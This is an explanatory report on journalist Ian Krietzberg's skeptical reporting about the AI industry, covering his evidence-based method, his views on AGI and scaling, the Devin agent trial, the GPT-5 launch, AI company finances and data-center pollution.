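# Ian Krietzberg's skeptical reporting on the AI industry

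## Krietzberg's career and how he checks AI claims

Ian Krietzberg is an American journalist who covers the artificial intelligence industry. Since 2025 he has written The Hidden Layer, a twice-weekly newsletter on the business of AI, for Puck, a news company that sells subscriptions to newsletters by prominent reporters. He earlier edited The Deep View, a free daily newsletter about AI, and wrote for the financial news site TheStreet. He usually takes an AI company's announcement or prediction and asks what evidence supports it. He often finds too little and is known as a skeptic, but he also reports advances. In July 2024, for example, The Deep View published his issues "OpenAI is on track to lose $5 billion this year" and "Google DeepMind achieves major math breakthrough" four days apart.

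Krietzberg's reporting often refers to large language models (LLMs), programs that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Predicting text lets them write, answer questions and produce computer code, and they power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. They also make mistakes, sometimes producing fluent text that is false.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. It has no agreed test, and definitions vary. In Puck's *Amazon's A.G.I. Prime* (2025), Krietzberg described the aim as models that "actually think like humans" and might eventually replace all human labor. The Amazon laboratory he covered meant something narrower, a system that can do whatever a person can do on a computer. How close a company is to AGI therefore depends on the definition used.

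Hype means claims about a product or its future, whether flattering or frightening, that go beyond the published evidence. In an April 2026 article for Puck, Krietzberg treated AI executives' warnings of mass job losses and even human extinction as an investment strategy, according to *Can AI Even Devise Its Own Messaging Strategy?* (2026) from the political news site Talking Points Memo. The site agreed with him, explaining that founders gain by making their product sound as disruptive as possible because venture investors fear missing the few bets that grow enormously.

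### From local news to Puck

Krietzberg began writing professionally in high school and was managing editor and editor-in-chief of his student newspaper, The Signal, until May 2022. His early outlets included Patch, a network of local news sites, and the business broadcaster CNBC. He then became a staff writer at TheStreet, covering technology and trending news (Roush, 2025, *Puck hires Krietzberg to cover artificial intelligence*).

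By July 2024, Krietzberg was editor-in-chief of The Deep View, and between July 19 and August 5 of that year it published an issue under his byline every weekday. He also hosted its long-form interview podcast, The Deep View: Conversations. He left both jobs in May 2025.

On June 3, 2025, Puck announced Krietzberg as its "partner and A.I. correspondent". He was the first person to hold the AI post there. His first Puck podcast, *A.I. Panic Disorder*, followed on June 27 and dealt with what people get right and wrong when they panic about AI. The Hidden Layer was running by early July. His stated beat narrowed somewhat with the move. At The Deep View he had listed ethics, neuroscience and philosophy among his subjects, while Puck presents him as a reporter on the business of AI and its ties to Wall Street and Washington.

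### The evidence test

Krietzberg explained his method in an interview with Talking Points, a newsletter from the firm JSA+Partners. Roush (2026) published the relevant passage that March in *Krietzberg on approaching the AI beat with skepticism*. Asked how he tells a real innovation from a marketing ploy, Krietzberg said that he has to "sit where the science is". He asks himself, "Do we have evidence to support these claims?", and he thinks the conversation can begin and end with the answer.

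This puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. Krietzberg only has to show that a product's maker has yet to prove it works, not that the product fails. To judge that, he turns to academics who have studied the underlying questions for decades. He thinks the basic questions, such as whether a machine can think, have not changed since the 1950s.

In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, for instance, Krietzberg (2025) presented OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-5 model alongside scores on standard tests and the reactions of two university researchers, David Bader and John Licato. He also pointed out that a reported drop in false statements came from OpenAI's internal evaluations. The article appeared on the day of the launch, however, so the researchers could offer only first impressions. These are better informed than a reporter's, but relying on them is a weakness in the method. Bader told Krietzberg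 that it takes millions of users to find a model's real limits.

Krietzberg had more evidence to work with when he covered Ash, a chatbot that the startup Slingshot markets for therapy. He interviewed a co-founder of the company, then tried the app himself and sent the transcripts to a psychiatrist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who could judge what the program had written instead of a company's description of it. One user's conversations cannot establish whether a therapy product helps patients, which would take a trial, but the check was independent. Krietzberg also reported what counted in the product's favor. His article opened with Ash asking whether he had kept in touch with a friend who had moved away. He wrote that the exchange "sort of had an impact on my life". He texted the friend the next day, although he had been planning to anyway.

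Krietzberg has more trouble handling forecasts than products. At a panel Puck held on AI and the news business, he said that three predictions were not "founded in any sort of evidence": that AI will keep improving at its current rate, that the rate will become exponential, and that AI will reach a point of self-improvement. He added that there was little clarity about what improvement even means. His complaint about measurement is reasonable, but the rest seems to me to apply his own test too strictly, or at least to need more argument than he gave on stage. Past improvement is some evidence about the near future, even if it can't settle how long the improvement will last.

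### AI in the newsroom

Krietzberg does not use AI in his own drafting. He believes that writers come to understand a topic by struggling through the early stages, Roush reports. He also doesn't let AI summarize documents or filter his inbox, because he has "paranoid trust issues" with any tool that takes him away from a primary source. This follows fairly directly from the evidence test. A machine-written summary of a court filing or research paper is a claim about what the document contains, and he would have to read the document to check it.

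He does not demand the same of everyone else. In spring 2026, after disclosures about how Fortune and several technology reporters were using AI, Puck's media correspondent Dylan Byers asked him whether this was the future of journalism. Roush (2026) published an excerpt on April 1 in *How AI is impacting business journalism*. Krietzberg answered that it depends on the business model. For the best writers, he said, AI is "nowhere near the point where the content is better". But AI suits outlets that depend on clicks and page views, because they need more copy at lower cost. He could imagine startups or faded brands reviving the content farm, a site that produces cheap articles in bulk to attract traffic, even if it meant losing their readers' trust.

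Byers also asked whether the real story was individual reporters experimenting or institutions quietly redesigning their work to cut costs. Krietzberg said it was "absolutely" the institutions. He was relaxed about the technology reporter Alex Heath, who begins a story by dictating it into Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He thought Heath had the credibility and track record to make that judgment, and that it was good the choice was Heath's own. He also saw a possible benefit for small news businesses, which could put more of their money into journalism if AI lowered the cost of administration, legal work and marketing.

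His distinction between a reporter's choice and an employer's cost-cutting is sensible, but readers still cannot easily tell from a finished article whether the writer checked what the software produced. Heath's track record gives them reason to trust Heath's work, but little reason to trust a newcomer who uses the same tools.

### A Deep View issue and a Hidden Layer story

The Deep View came out daily and was advertised as a five-minute read, so each issue had to cover a lot quickly. Krietzberg's *The results of Sam Altman's expansive UBI study are in*, the issue of July 23, 2024, has a fairly typical mix of stories, but the lead story is unusually long, and he warned readers about that at the top.

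This issue of the newsletter opens with its regular "AI for Good" feature, here about reforestation in Kenya. The Kenyan government planned to plant some 15 billion trees by 2032 and was using an IBM model that analyzes geographical data to measure deforestation and track progress, block by block. Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, told the newsletter that the model had been "a game-changer". Thigo represented IBM's partner in the project, and the item gives no accuracy figure and cites no outside researcher, so its evidence is thin by the standard Krietzberg set out in 2026. He appears to have been less exacting with a hopeful story about trees than with one about AGI, though a short feature leaves little room for checking.

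Short news items come next. In one, Krietzberg relays a Reuters report that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was designing a chip for China that would comply with American export rules. He adds that Nvidia declined to comment and that China's share of the company's data-center revenue had fallen from 19% to 14% in a year. Two startup funding rounds and a handful of links to other outlets follow, then a preview of the quarterly results due from Google and Tesla. The preview includes his judgment that Elon Musk's promises about self-driving taxis had not come close to being met.

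An ad from the issue's sponsor, the investing platform Public, appears between the earnings preview and the lead story. It promotes building a portfolio with "AI-powered insights and analysis". According to a disclosure at the end of the issue, Public's AI research tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, may give inaccurate answers and should not be the basis for investment decisions.

The lead story concerns a study of universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment from the state to everyone. Krietzberg first reports who funded the study, how it worked and what it found, and includes an economist's objection to the policy. After the label "My problem with the idea of UBI", he argues in the first person until the end, and this opinion takes up more than half of the story. To his credit, the label shows readers where the reporting stops, but the headline calls the subject "another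 dose of AI hype" before they reach the findings. The illustration is credited "Created with AI by The Deep View", so the newsletter evidently used AI for pictures in 2024, though Krietzberg later refused to use it for drafts and summaries.

In reader polls at the end of the issue, Krietzberg asks which of two kinds of image is real and what readers think of basic income. He also prints the results of the previous poll, on AI in athletics, in which 30% thought using it to help athletes train was not a bad idea and 16% said they would never use it. He presents these results only as the views of subscribers who chose to respond.

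Thigo is the only person in the issue who speaks directly to the newsletter. The rest of the material comes from other outlets, published research and older public statements. The Hidden Layer works differently. Its July 10, 2025, issue, for example, paired a piece on Microsoft's computational biology research with an interview with Anastasis Germanidis, co-founder of the AI video company Runway, as Krietzberg announced at the time.

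Krietzberg's August 2025 story on Amazon grew out of a 45-minute conversation with Danielle Perszyk, a cognitive scientist at the company's AGI Labs. Amazon set up the lab in late 2024 after hiring the top executives of the startup Adept. Perszyk described a "meta interface" that would work out a person's goal and show only the button needed at that moment. To get there, her team was building agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. She told Krietzberg that the ingredients for agents are "categorically different" from those behind LLMs, because an agent has to learn from a much wider range of skills and human interactions.

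That account would be hard to find in a roundup of other outlets' news, but Perszyk works for the company whose prospects she is describing. In his Puck story, Krietzberg addresses this mainly through attribution and context. He attributes the 90 percent reliability figure for Nova Act, Amazon's web browser agent, to the company and specifies that it covers particular business uses. He notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had launched similar agents months earlier and that those agents had been prone to errors. He also warns that an agent's mistakes can do more damage when it is taking actions than when it is writing text. These cautions are useful, but they do not test the 90 percent figure. To test it, he would have needed someone outside Amazon to run the agent, much as he had the psychiatrist read the Ash transcripts.

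### Who pays for the reporting

The Deep View is free and carries advertising. By its own count, it had more than 450,000 readers, including people who worked at Google, Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm a16z. As its editor, Krietzberg depended on sponsors who might be selling AI products, and he wrote for many people whose employers he covered. Either could have tempted him to go easy on the industry, but the July 2024 issue shows no sign of this. His attack on Silicon Valley's motives runs directly beneath an advertisement for an AI investment tool. The daily deadline may well have constrained him more, since it left little time to test a claim before repeating it.

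Puck, which charges readers for access, gives its reporters equity in the company and a share of its revenue, according to The Verge's *Can Puck's CEO reinvent the news business for the influencer age?* (2026), which describes a collision between influencers' incentives and the rigor of traditional journalism. In Puck's early model, part of a writer's pay depended directly on the subscribers they attracted, as Digiday's *How to grow a creator-based newsletter business, with Puck's Sarah Personette* explains. The company has since been building its newsletters into brands that are somewhat independent of their authors. It also takes commercial partners for events, such as the property company Tishman Speyer for the panel on AI and the news business.

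These arrangements could put opposing pressures on Krietzberg. A correspondent who relies on access needs executives and researchers to keep taking his calls, which is a reason to be gentle with them. But subscribers who came for a skeptic may expect him to remain one, which gives him a financial reason to be slow to change his mind when the evidence changes. Only his articles can show whether either pressure has affected his judgment.

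Krietzberg has raised a different worry about the subscription model. He told the Puck panel that his work sits behind a paywall, but that aggregators can still get exclusive reporting through outlets that have licensing deals with AI companies, "and therefore no one is really protected".

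## AGI, scaling and the limits of language models

Krietzberg stated his position on AGI most plainly in July 2024, in the opinion half of his Deep View story on basic income. He wrote that "there is no scientific evidence that AGI will ever be possible", a point he said he had made often. He wrote that AGI might be decades or centuries away, or might never be built, and called it "a possibility, but not a guarantee".

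That passage conflates three claims: that AGI may be impossible, that nobody knows when it would arrive, and that companies talk as if it were certain. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and some are better supported than others.

### Whether AGI is possible, and when

Krietzberg's wording about whether AGI is possible goes further than his position. He called AGI a possibility, so he evidently accepted that a lack of proof that something can exist is not evidence that it can't. But read strictly, his sentence denies that there is any evidence that AGI is possible, and the general intelligence of human beings is at least one large piece of evidence that it is.

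Krietzberg heard this reply within two months from Gary Marcus, who shares most of his doubts. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and probably the best-known critic of LLMs. In September 2024 he came on Krietzberg's podcast to discuss his book *Taming Silicon Valley*. When Krietzberg raised the debate over whether general intelligence is possible, Marcus said it was "certainly possible". He argued that the brain is a physical machine that processes information, much as the heart is a mechanical pump, so some kind of information processing produces general intelligence. He saw no principled reason why engineers could not build it. He compared the present state of AI to Leonardo da Vinci's idea for a helicopter, which had to wait for engines and materials that did not yet exist.

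The argument needs the premise that thinking is a kind of information processing, which some philosophers reject. Even if they are wrong, we can learn little from the brain about whether LLMs could become generally intelligent, or at what cost. The helicopter is also a convenient example, because we already know that helicopters work. Still, the argument offers the kind of evidence that Krietzberg said did not exist. He could more easily have defended the claim, which Marcus accepts, that nobody has shown that the methods AI companies now use will lead to AGI.

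A narrower goal, such as the Amazon lab's, is also harder to call impossible than a machine that thinks as people do.

Krietzberg's claim about timing holds up better. Marcus was sure that AGI would come within 200 years and thought it might take only 20, a range so wide that it more or less supports the claim. Elon Musk had predicted AGI by the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong, and a friend of Marcus's raised the stake to $10 million, but Musk did not respond. The deadline passed without a system that most researchers would call AGI.

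The date of AGI is uncertain, but some dates are more likely than others. Krietzberg made a forecast in the basic income essay, writing that he did not expect "a true workforce-erasing AGI anytime soon". The natural evidence for that forecast is how fast models have been improving, which optimists also cite. Fast improvement has to count against his doubts if slow improvement supports them.

Krietzberg wrote that companies talked as if AGI were assured. He was largely right about OpenAI, though the clearest example came later. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Other companies were less committed. Puck's summary of the Amazon story that Krietzberg (2025) shared that August described others as having abandoned the pursuit of AGI.

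### Diminishing returns

The podcast with Marcus also covered scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and using more data and computing power. Krietzberg brought up Marcus's 2022 argument that deep learning, the family of methods behind LLMs, was hitting a wall, and said "we're seeing a decent amount of evidence" for it. Marcus interrupted to say that a better phrase would be a point of diminishing returns.

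By his account, progress had been spectacular from about 2020 to 2023 and incremental since. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 more than two years earlier, and he thought nothing released since deserved the name GPT-5. Image and video generation were still getting better, but he thought the models' reliability had stopped improving. He gave the example of a chatbot that had invented a pet chicken for him, named Henrietta.

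Krietzberg's next questions assumed the slowdown was real. He asked about the many people on Twitter who believed that AI was improving exponentially, and then about investors who had "started to realize that there are diminishing returns". He did not ask Marcus what result would change his mind, or why GPT-5 could not merely be late. This is perhaps unsurprising, since interviews with authors about their new books tend to be friendly, but Krietzberg asks AI companies for evidence and was less demanding of a critic here.

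Marcus said that anyone claiming exponential progress has to plot the data and fit a curve, and that most of the influencers who use the word "exponential" have never done so. The same test applies to claims of diminishing returns, and neither man offered a curve. Marcus instead relied on OpenAI's product names, guessing that models such as GPT-4o were probably failed attempts at GPT-5. Product names are weak evidence about a company's research because marketing and timing also affect them.

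### Devin and the reliability of agents

Krietzberg had firmer evidence when he wrote about Devin, which the startup Cognition launched in March 2024 as an AI software engineer. It cost at least $500 a month. In *Everyone is freaking out over DeepSeek. Here’s why*, a Deep View issue from January 2025, he reported on a month-long test by three researchers at Answer.AI, a separate research lab. They gave Devin 20 tasks, which included starting new projects, doing research and modifying existing code. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three results were inconclusive.

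The time the researchers spent trying to rescue Devin's failed tasks bothered them more than the failures themselves. Devin could spend days on an approach that could not work. They found no pattern that predicted which tasks it would complete, since tasks similar to its early successes failed in unexpected ways. Johno Whitaker, one of the three researchers, said the tasks Devin could do were so small that he might as well do them himself, and that he expected it to fail on anything large enough to save him time.

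An agent with a low success rate can waste more time than it saves. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p*, a success saves *s* hours, and a failure wastes *c* hours. Delegating saves time on average only if *p* × *s* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. At Devin's 15% success rate, a success would have to save nearly six times as many hours as a failure wasted, compared with only a third as many at 75%. Users could avoid the problem if they knew in advance which tasks would succeed, but the researchers couldn't predict this.

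Krietzberg drew a broad conclusion from Answer.AI's trial of Devin, writing that it had "massive implications" for the agents that companies were promoting, and that the promise of automation "might well kill the agent before it gains any traction". The trial's twenty tasks were too few to support this. Even if they had been a random sample of Devin's work, which they were not, its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The trial also covered only one product at one moment. Krietzberg's prediction about agents in general depended on success rates staying low, which Answer.AI had not tested.

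He also blamed the trouble on hallucination, which normally means a model presenting a false statement as fact. But some of what the researchers described was closer to bad planning, in which an agent failed to notice that it was stuck. Making a model more truthful would not necessarily teach it when to give up.

The trial was a good test of Devin itself, though, because people outside Cognition used the product for a month on varied work and reported both successes and failures. Cognition did not reply to Krietzberg's request for comment. In the same issue, he took a cheaply trained model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that scaling is "not a law".

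He remained open to agents after this. In September 2025 he covered Aloe, a startup whose system could apparently build and check its own tools to answer questions more reliably. Puck ran the story under the title "Dawn of the Self-Building A.I."

### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Krietzberg's article for Puck, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, begins with Altman's briefing to reporters. Altman called the model a "major upgrade", a "significant step along the path to A.G.I." and "very A.G.I.-like", and said it could create a whole piece of software instantly. He also expected "orders of magnitude more gains" from more computing power, better data and better training environments, though they would require heavy spending.

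Krietzberg answered that AGI was "entirely hypothetical" and that it was not clear anyone would ever reach it. His view had not changed since July 2024. He was more positive about GPT-5 than his headline suggested, calling it "a pretty impressive upgrade". He reported that it scored 74.9% on SWE-bench, a fixed set of tasks that tests how well models fix real problems in existing software. In a demonstration, an OpenAI researcher used a two-paragraph prompt to make a web app in under a minute. Krietzberg, who had only watched the demo, was sensibly cautious and described the app as "seemingly functional".

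The SWE-bench score was an achievement, but it does not mean GPT-5 could do three-quarters of a software engineer's job, because the benchmark presents problems that somebody has already identified and fixed. Whitaker's complaint about Devin concerned larger, messier work. Krietzberg also listed measures on which GPT-5 looked less impressive. Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, scored well above it on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5 could take in less than half as much text at once as OpenAI's own GPT-4.1.

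Krietzberg thought GPT-5's design set it apart. The system combined a fast model for ordinary questions with a slower "reasoning" model for difficult ones, and a program called a router chose between them for each prompt. He asked OpenAI whether new or hybrid architectures accounted for the improvements, but the company did not clarify.

The two academics quoted in the article were the most critical. John Licato, who directs a lab on machine reasoning at the University of South Florida, said, "This is GPT-4.2. Absolutely nothing groundbreaking here". He had expected better video processing or a significant hardware integration. But he also said that GPT-5 was better, and disappointed only because people expected more from such a big version number. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, called the coding gains "low-hanging fruit", because Anthropic's Claude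 was already the stronger coding assistant. "The improvements are slowing down," he told Krietzberg. He considered OpenAI's advances engineering achievements rather than evidence that AGI was imminent.

Krietzberg himself went further, writing that a "downshift in the pace of innovation from giant leaps to incremental gains" had become a defining feature of the industry. He supported this with the two academics' opinions and with reports that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he also noted that competition had pushed companies to release smaller upgrades more often, which could also explain the smaller step. He named several models that OpenAI had released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including o1 and o3. A company that releases a model every few months will make smaller steps than one that waits two years, even if both are improving at the same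 speed. Krietzberg did not compare the pace of improvement over equal periods, which he needed to do to show a slowdown.

He then predicted that many of the most important future advances would probably involve "more prosaic concerns" such as user interfaces and finding products that customers want.

In the days after the launch, customers mourned older models they had come to treat as friends or therapists, and developers complained of worse performance. Fortune (2025) reported that many blamed the router. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that Altman admitted OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the release. This supports Krietzberg's view that the launch fell short of what was advertised, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of AI research, because a user whose hard question is routed to the weaker model gets a poor answer however good the stronger one is.

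Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* repeated its writer's advice that release day is the worst day to review a model, because so much is still unknown. Platformer later judged GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding and some other tasks. That judgment is closer to Krietzberg's description of an impressive upgrade than to Licato's "nothing groundbreaking".

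### Marcus after GPT-5

Five days after GPT-5 launched, Krietzberg published a conversation with Marcus about the fallout. Marcus had already written in *GPT-5*, an August 9 essay, that the system was "not a terrible model" but barely better than Grok 4, which had come out the month before. He admitted one bad mistake, which was expecting OpenAI to save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

Marcus's main argument was about what he calls distribution shift. He has maintained since the 1990s that neural networks, the kind of program underlying LLMs, do badly on problems that differ too much from the examples they were trained on. He cited a new Arizona State University study of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers called this reasoning "a brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the training data. If they were right,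 making the same kind of model larger would never be enough for AGI. Marcus wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and representations of the world.

Many people agreed with him about scaling. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*, cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which most researchers doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. Someone can doubt that and still expect rapid progress, but that August people often confused doubt about scaling with doubt about progress. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, compared the initial training of a model to building a car and later training to souping it up, and argued that the industry had turned to the latter because bigger models no longer brought the expected gains. He also quoted Marcus, who said he did not hear many companies call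 the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024.

The case for a slowdown looked broader than it was because Marcus kept reappearing in it. He was Krietzberg's guest twice, one of Newport's sources and the subject of Lichtenberg's article. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, the only person Krietzberg quoted who thought the model was a big step was Altman, whose company was selling it. Quoting an independent researcher who expected progress to continue would have made the article stronger, even if Krietzberg had sided with Bader in the end.

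### What models could do by late 2026

In his essay on GPT-5, Marcus asked how AI could be expected to make discoveries when it still got published research wrong. An answer came within seven months, in March 2026, when the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, Knuth called it a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI one of these days.

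OpenAI announced a much larger result in September 2026, when it said it had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar award. Fortune (2026) reported that shortly before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used both companies' models to solve several related problems and had found a strikingly similar solution to one part of the prize problem. They started from an idea pioneered by the mathematicians Diego Cordoba and Luis Martinez-Zoroa, then used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex to carry it through.

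These results don't settle whether AGI is possible or when it might come. In Buckmaster's case, people chose the problem and supplied the approach. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because experts can check a proof before anyone relies on it, whereas an agent that changes a company's records may do damage before anyone checks its work.

But they do count heavily against what Krietzberg said about the trend. His judgment that GPT-5 was a strong upgrade but not a breakthrough concerned a single release and still looks fair. So does his report on what Devin could do in January 2025. His "downshift" was a claim about the whole industry, and it would have led readers to expect much less than what followed, as would his prediction about prosaic advances. Better interfaces may well have mattered to customers, but within about a year of his article models were helping to solve problems that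 mathematicians had been unable to solve. His suggestion that unreliability might stop agents from catching on has also held up badly, given that Buckmaster and Alpöge were using one for research.

Marcus's reply would save part of the argument. At a software conference in 2026, he said that pure LLMs still would not reach AGI and that AI companies had quietly begun adding symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, according to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026). If so, recent progress does not vindicate scaling alone. But a critic who counts every successful system as a hybrid can never be wrong about pure LLMs. In August 2025, Altman had already credited better data and training environments as well as computing power. For someone judging a company's claims about its next product, whether the product works matters more than which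 tradition of AI research deserves the credit.

In spring 2026 Krietzberg was still applying his evidence test, which remains a good one for claims about AGI. But he usually asks for the word of an independent expert who has worked on the problem, and Knuth had by then provided that on the question of whether models were still making large advances.

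## Investment, energy, training data and jobs

In July 2024, The Information, a technology news site, used internal financial data to estimate OpenAI's costs, which Krietzberg had wanted to see for months. He went through the estimates the next day in *OpenAI is on track to lose $5 billion this year*. They showed OpenAI spending about $4 billion a year on the Microsoft servers that ran its models, up to $3 billion on training and perhaps $1.5 billion on staff. That came to $8.5 billion, against $3.4 billion in annualized revenue, which is a short period's sales scaled up to a full year.

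In a piece that ended with "Bubble, burst," Krietzberg thought the numbers added "a lot of credence" to the idea of a bubble, in which investors pay far more for companies than the companies' profits will ever justify. He argued that investors were really paying for AGI, and he didn't know how much longer they would keep paying if it didn't arrive.

The loss estimate held up. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Is Putting Profits First*, citing a New York Times story, reported that OpenAI told potential investors to expect a $5 billion loss for 2024 on revenue of about $3.7 billion. In 2025 it lost $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter by the AI critic Ed Zitron. If both figures count losses in the same way, OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue rose from about $1.35 to $1.60. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith,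 2025) described company documents that forecast an operating loss of roughly $74 billion in 2028 and a profit by 2030.

Losses alone do not make a bubble, however. Epoch AI, a research group, explains how a company could make money on each model and still lose money every year. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $2 billion after running costs, while the company spends $4 billion on its successor. The first model has earned twice its development cost, but the company loses $2 billion that year. This works only as long as each new model pays for itself, and Epoch AI cautions against taking AI executives' word that their models do.

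Investors were more patient than Krietzberg expected. Marcus said on Krietzberg's podcast in September 2024 that OpenAI might sell shares at a $100 billion valuation and have to accept $50 billion a year later. OpenAI raised money at $157 billion that October, and a year later its employees sold shares at $500 billion. Valuations also rise in a bubble, so revenue is better evidence. Krietzberg's 2024 article put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $800 million. By May 2026 it had reached $65 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that Where's Your Ed At cites with some suspicion about how Anthropic calculates the figure. Even if the true figure was much lower, customers were paying for much more than a promise of AGI.

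Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Krietzberg gave it the lead headline on July 24, 2024, and the next day described it as roughly on par with the closed models. He also reported Marcus's view that it had essentially eliminated OpenAI's moat, its protection against competitors. The concern was reasonable, since it is hard to charge for something a rival gives away. But judging by the revenue figures, many customers seem to have kept paying anyway.

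### DeepSeek and Nvidia's fall

Low-cost competition drew much more attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that the company said matched OpenAI's o1 on a few benchmarks. Krietzberg pointed out on January 28 that the figure alarming investors was for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, reportedly trained for about $5.6 million on some 2,000 older Nvidia chips. He warned that training is only one of many costs, and that DeepSeek's true costs were "likely way higher than they seem".

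He was right to be careful. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 bases its cost figure on about 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, as well as the cost of serving customers, which made up nearly half of OpenAI's estimated spending in an article Krietzberg had written six months earlier.

Nvidia closed down 17% on January 27 and lost about $600 billion in market value, a Wall Street record. Krietzberg took the sell-off to mean that investors had finally begun to question whether AI development cost too much. But investors seem to have had a narrower fear, that AI companies would need less hardware, which would hurt Nvidia but help its customers. Broadcom and TSMC, which also depend on demand for chips, fell 17% and 14%, while Microsoft, a huge buyer of chips, fell only 2%.

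Krietzberg's prediction this time was more careful than "Bubble, burst," and readers could check it. If Nvidia and the others were to "fall hard and stay down" through earnings season, he wrote, "one might argue that the bubble has begun to burst". He also quoted two analysts who thought the panic was overdone. One of them, Dan Ives of Wedbush, considered it a good time to buy Nvidia.

Ives turned out to be closer to right. Nvidia's shares did poorly in the spring, but in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion, and in October it passed $5 trillion. Spending also rose. Meta had planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, but by October it expected to spend at least $70 billion.

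In the same issue, he wrote that scaling is "not a law", nor the only or best way to improve models. DeepSeek showed that better engineering can substitute for some computing power. But the so-called scaling laws describe what happens when developers apply more computing power to a given method. In a simple version, a model's prediction error falls as *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is computing power and *a* and *b* are positive constants. A method that uses computing power *k* times as efficiently has an error of *a* × (*kC*)^(−*b*). This error is lower at every value of *C*, but it still falls as *C* grows. A company with DeepSeek's methods and far more chips would therefore expect to do better than DeepSeek.

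It is still unclear whether AI investment is a bubble. In its Financial Stability Report of December 2025, the Bank of England judged share prices to be materially stretched, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI, and warned about the industry's growing use of debt. Marcus had told Krietzberg that early employees and fund managers would do well out of a bubble while late investors, such as pension savers, took the losses. When companies borrow, their lenders can lose money too, and financial trouble spreads more easily.

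Krietzberg continued to follow the industry's financing after he moved to Puck. In September 2025 he reposted a comment on an interview with Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, about the 17 gigawatts of data centers that OpenAI had promised. Luria said "of course there isn't enough capital for all of this", but that there was enough to keep going for a little while longer. This version of the bubble argument is more useful than a loss figure because it compares a specific plan with the money available to pay for it.

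### Pollution and nuclear power

The one clear benefit Krietzberg saw in DeepSeek was that its methods might lead to AI that used fewer resources. But Stacy Rasgon, the other analyst he quoted, expected any freed-up computing capacity to get "absorbed". Krietzberg returned to the problem two weeks later in an issue of The Deep View titled "The sustainability problem of Jevons' Paradox". The economist William Stanley Jevons had argued in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines increased coal use, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Likewise, if an AI model needs half as much energy per answer but people ask for three times as many answers, total energy use rises by half.

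He had already devoted a December 2024 issue, "The public health crisis of AI", to what that energy does to people's lungs. Sharing it online, Krietzberg called the harm "severe" and attributed it all to air pollution. He was almost certainly referring to *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by scientists at Caltech and the University of California, Riverside. They counted pollution across a data center's whole life, from the manufacture of its chips to the power plants that supply it. The main danger is fine particles, 2.5 micrometers across or smaller, which penetrate deep into the lungs.

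The study projected as many as 1,300 premature deaths a year in the United States by 2030, according to Caltech's *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes* puts the projected health burden at up to $20 billion a year. Households near some of the power plants, such as those in Mason County, West Virginia, could face more than 200 times the burden of other households.

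These are the upper ends of projections, and data centers also store files and run ordinary websites, so "crisis of AI" overstates AI's share of the total. The estimate for backup generators in Northern Virginia is closer to present conditions. UC Riverside (2024) reported that their pollution drifts as far as New York and costs the region $190 million to $260 million a year, and that it would cost ten times as much if the generators emitted all that their permits allow. The places downwind get no compensation. Krietzberg was right to treat this as a cost of the industry, even though it would never appear in OpenAI's accounts.

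Nuclear plants would avoid most of that air pollution. In "A.I. Goes Nuclear!" (November 2025), Krietzberg covered the bets OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were making on nuclear energy, along with safety experts' warnings that weaker regulation could create new risks. He thought the White House often echoed the companies' language when it argued for deregulation.

The agreements that technology companies had announced by June 2026 could supply up to 13 gigawatts, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is less than the 17 gigawatts OpenAI alone had promised. Nuclear projects also often take ten to twenty years, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, and ProPublica reports that the United States has completed only three new reactors in the last 25 years. Companies that need power within a few years therefore have a strong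 reason to want faster licensing.

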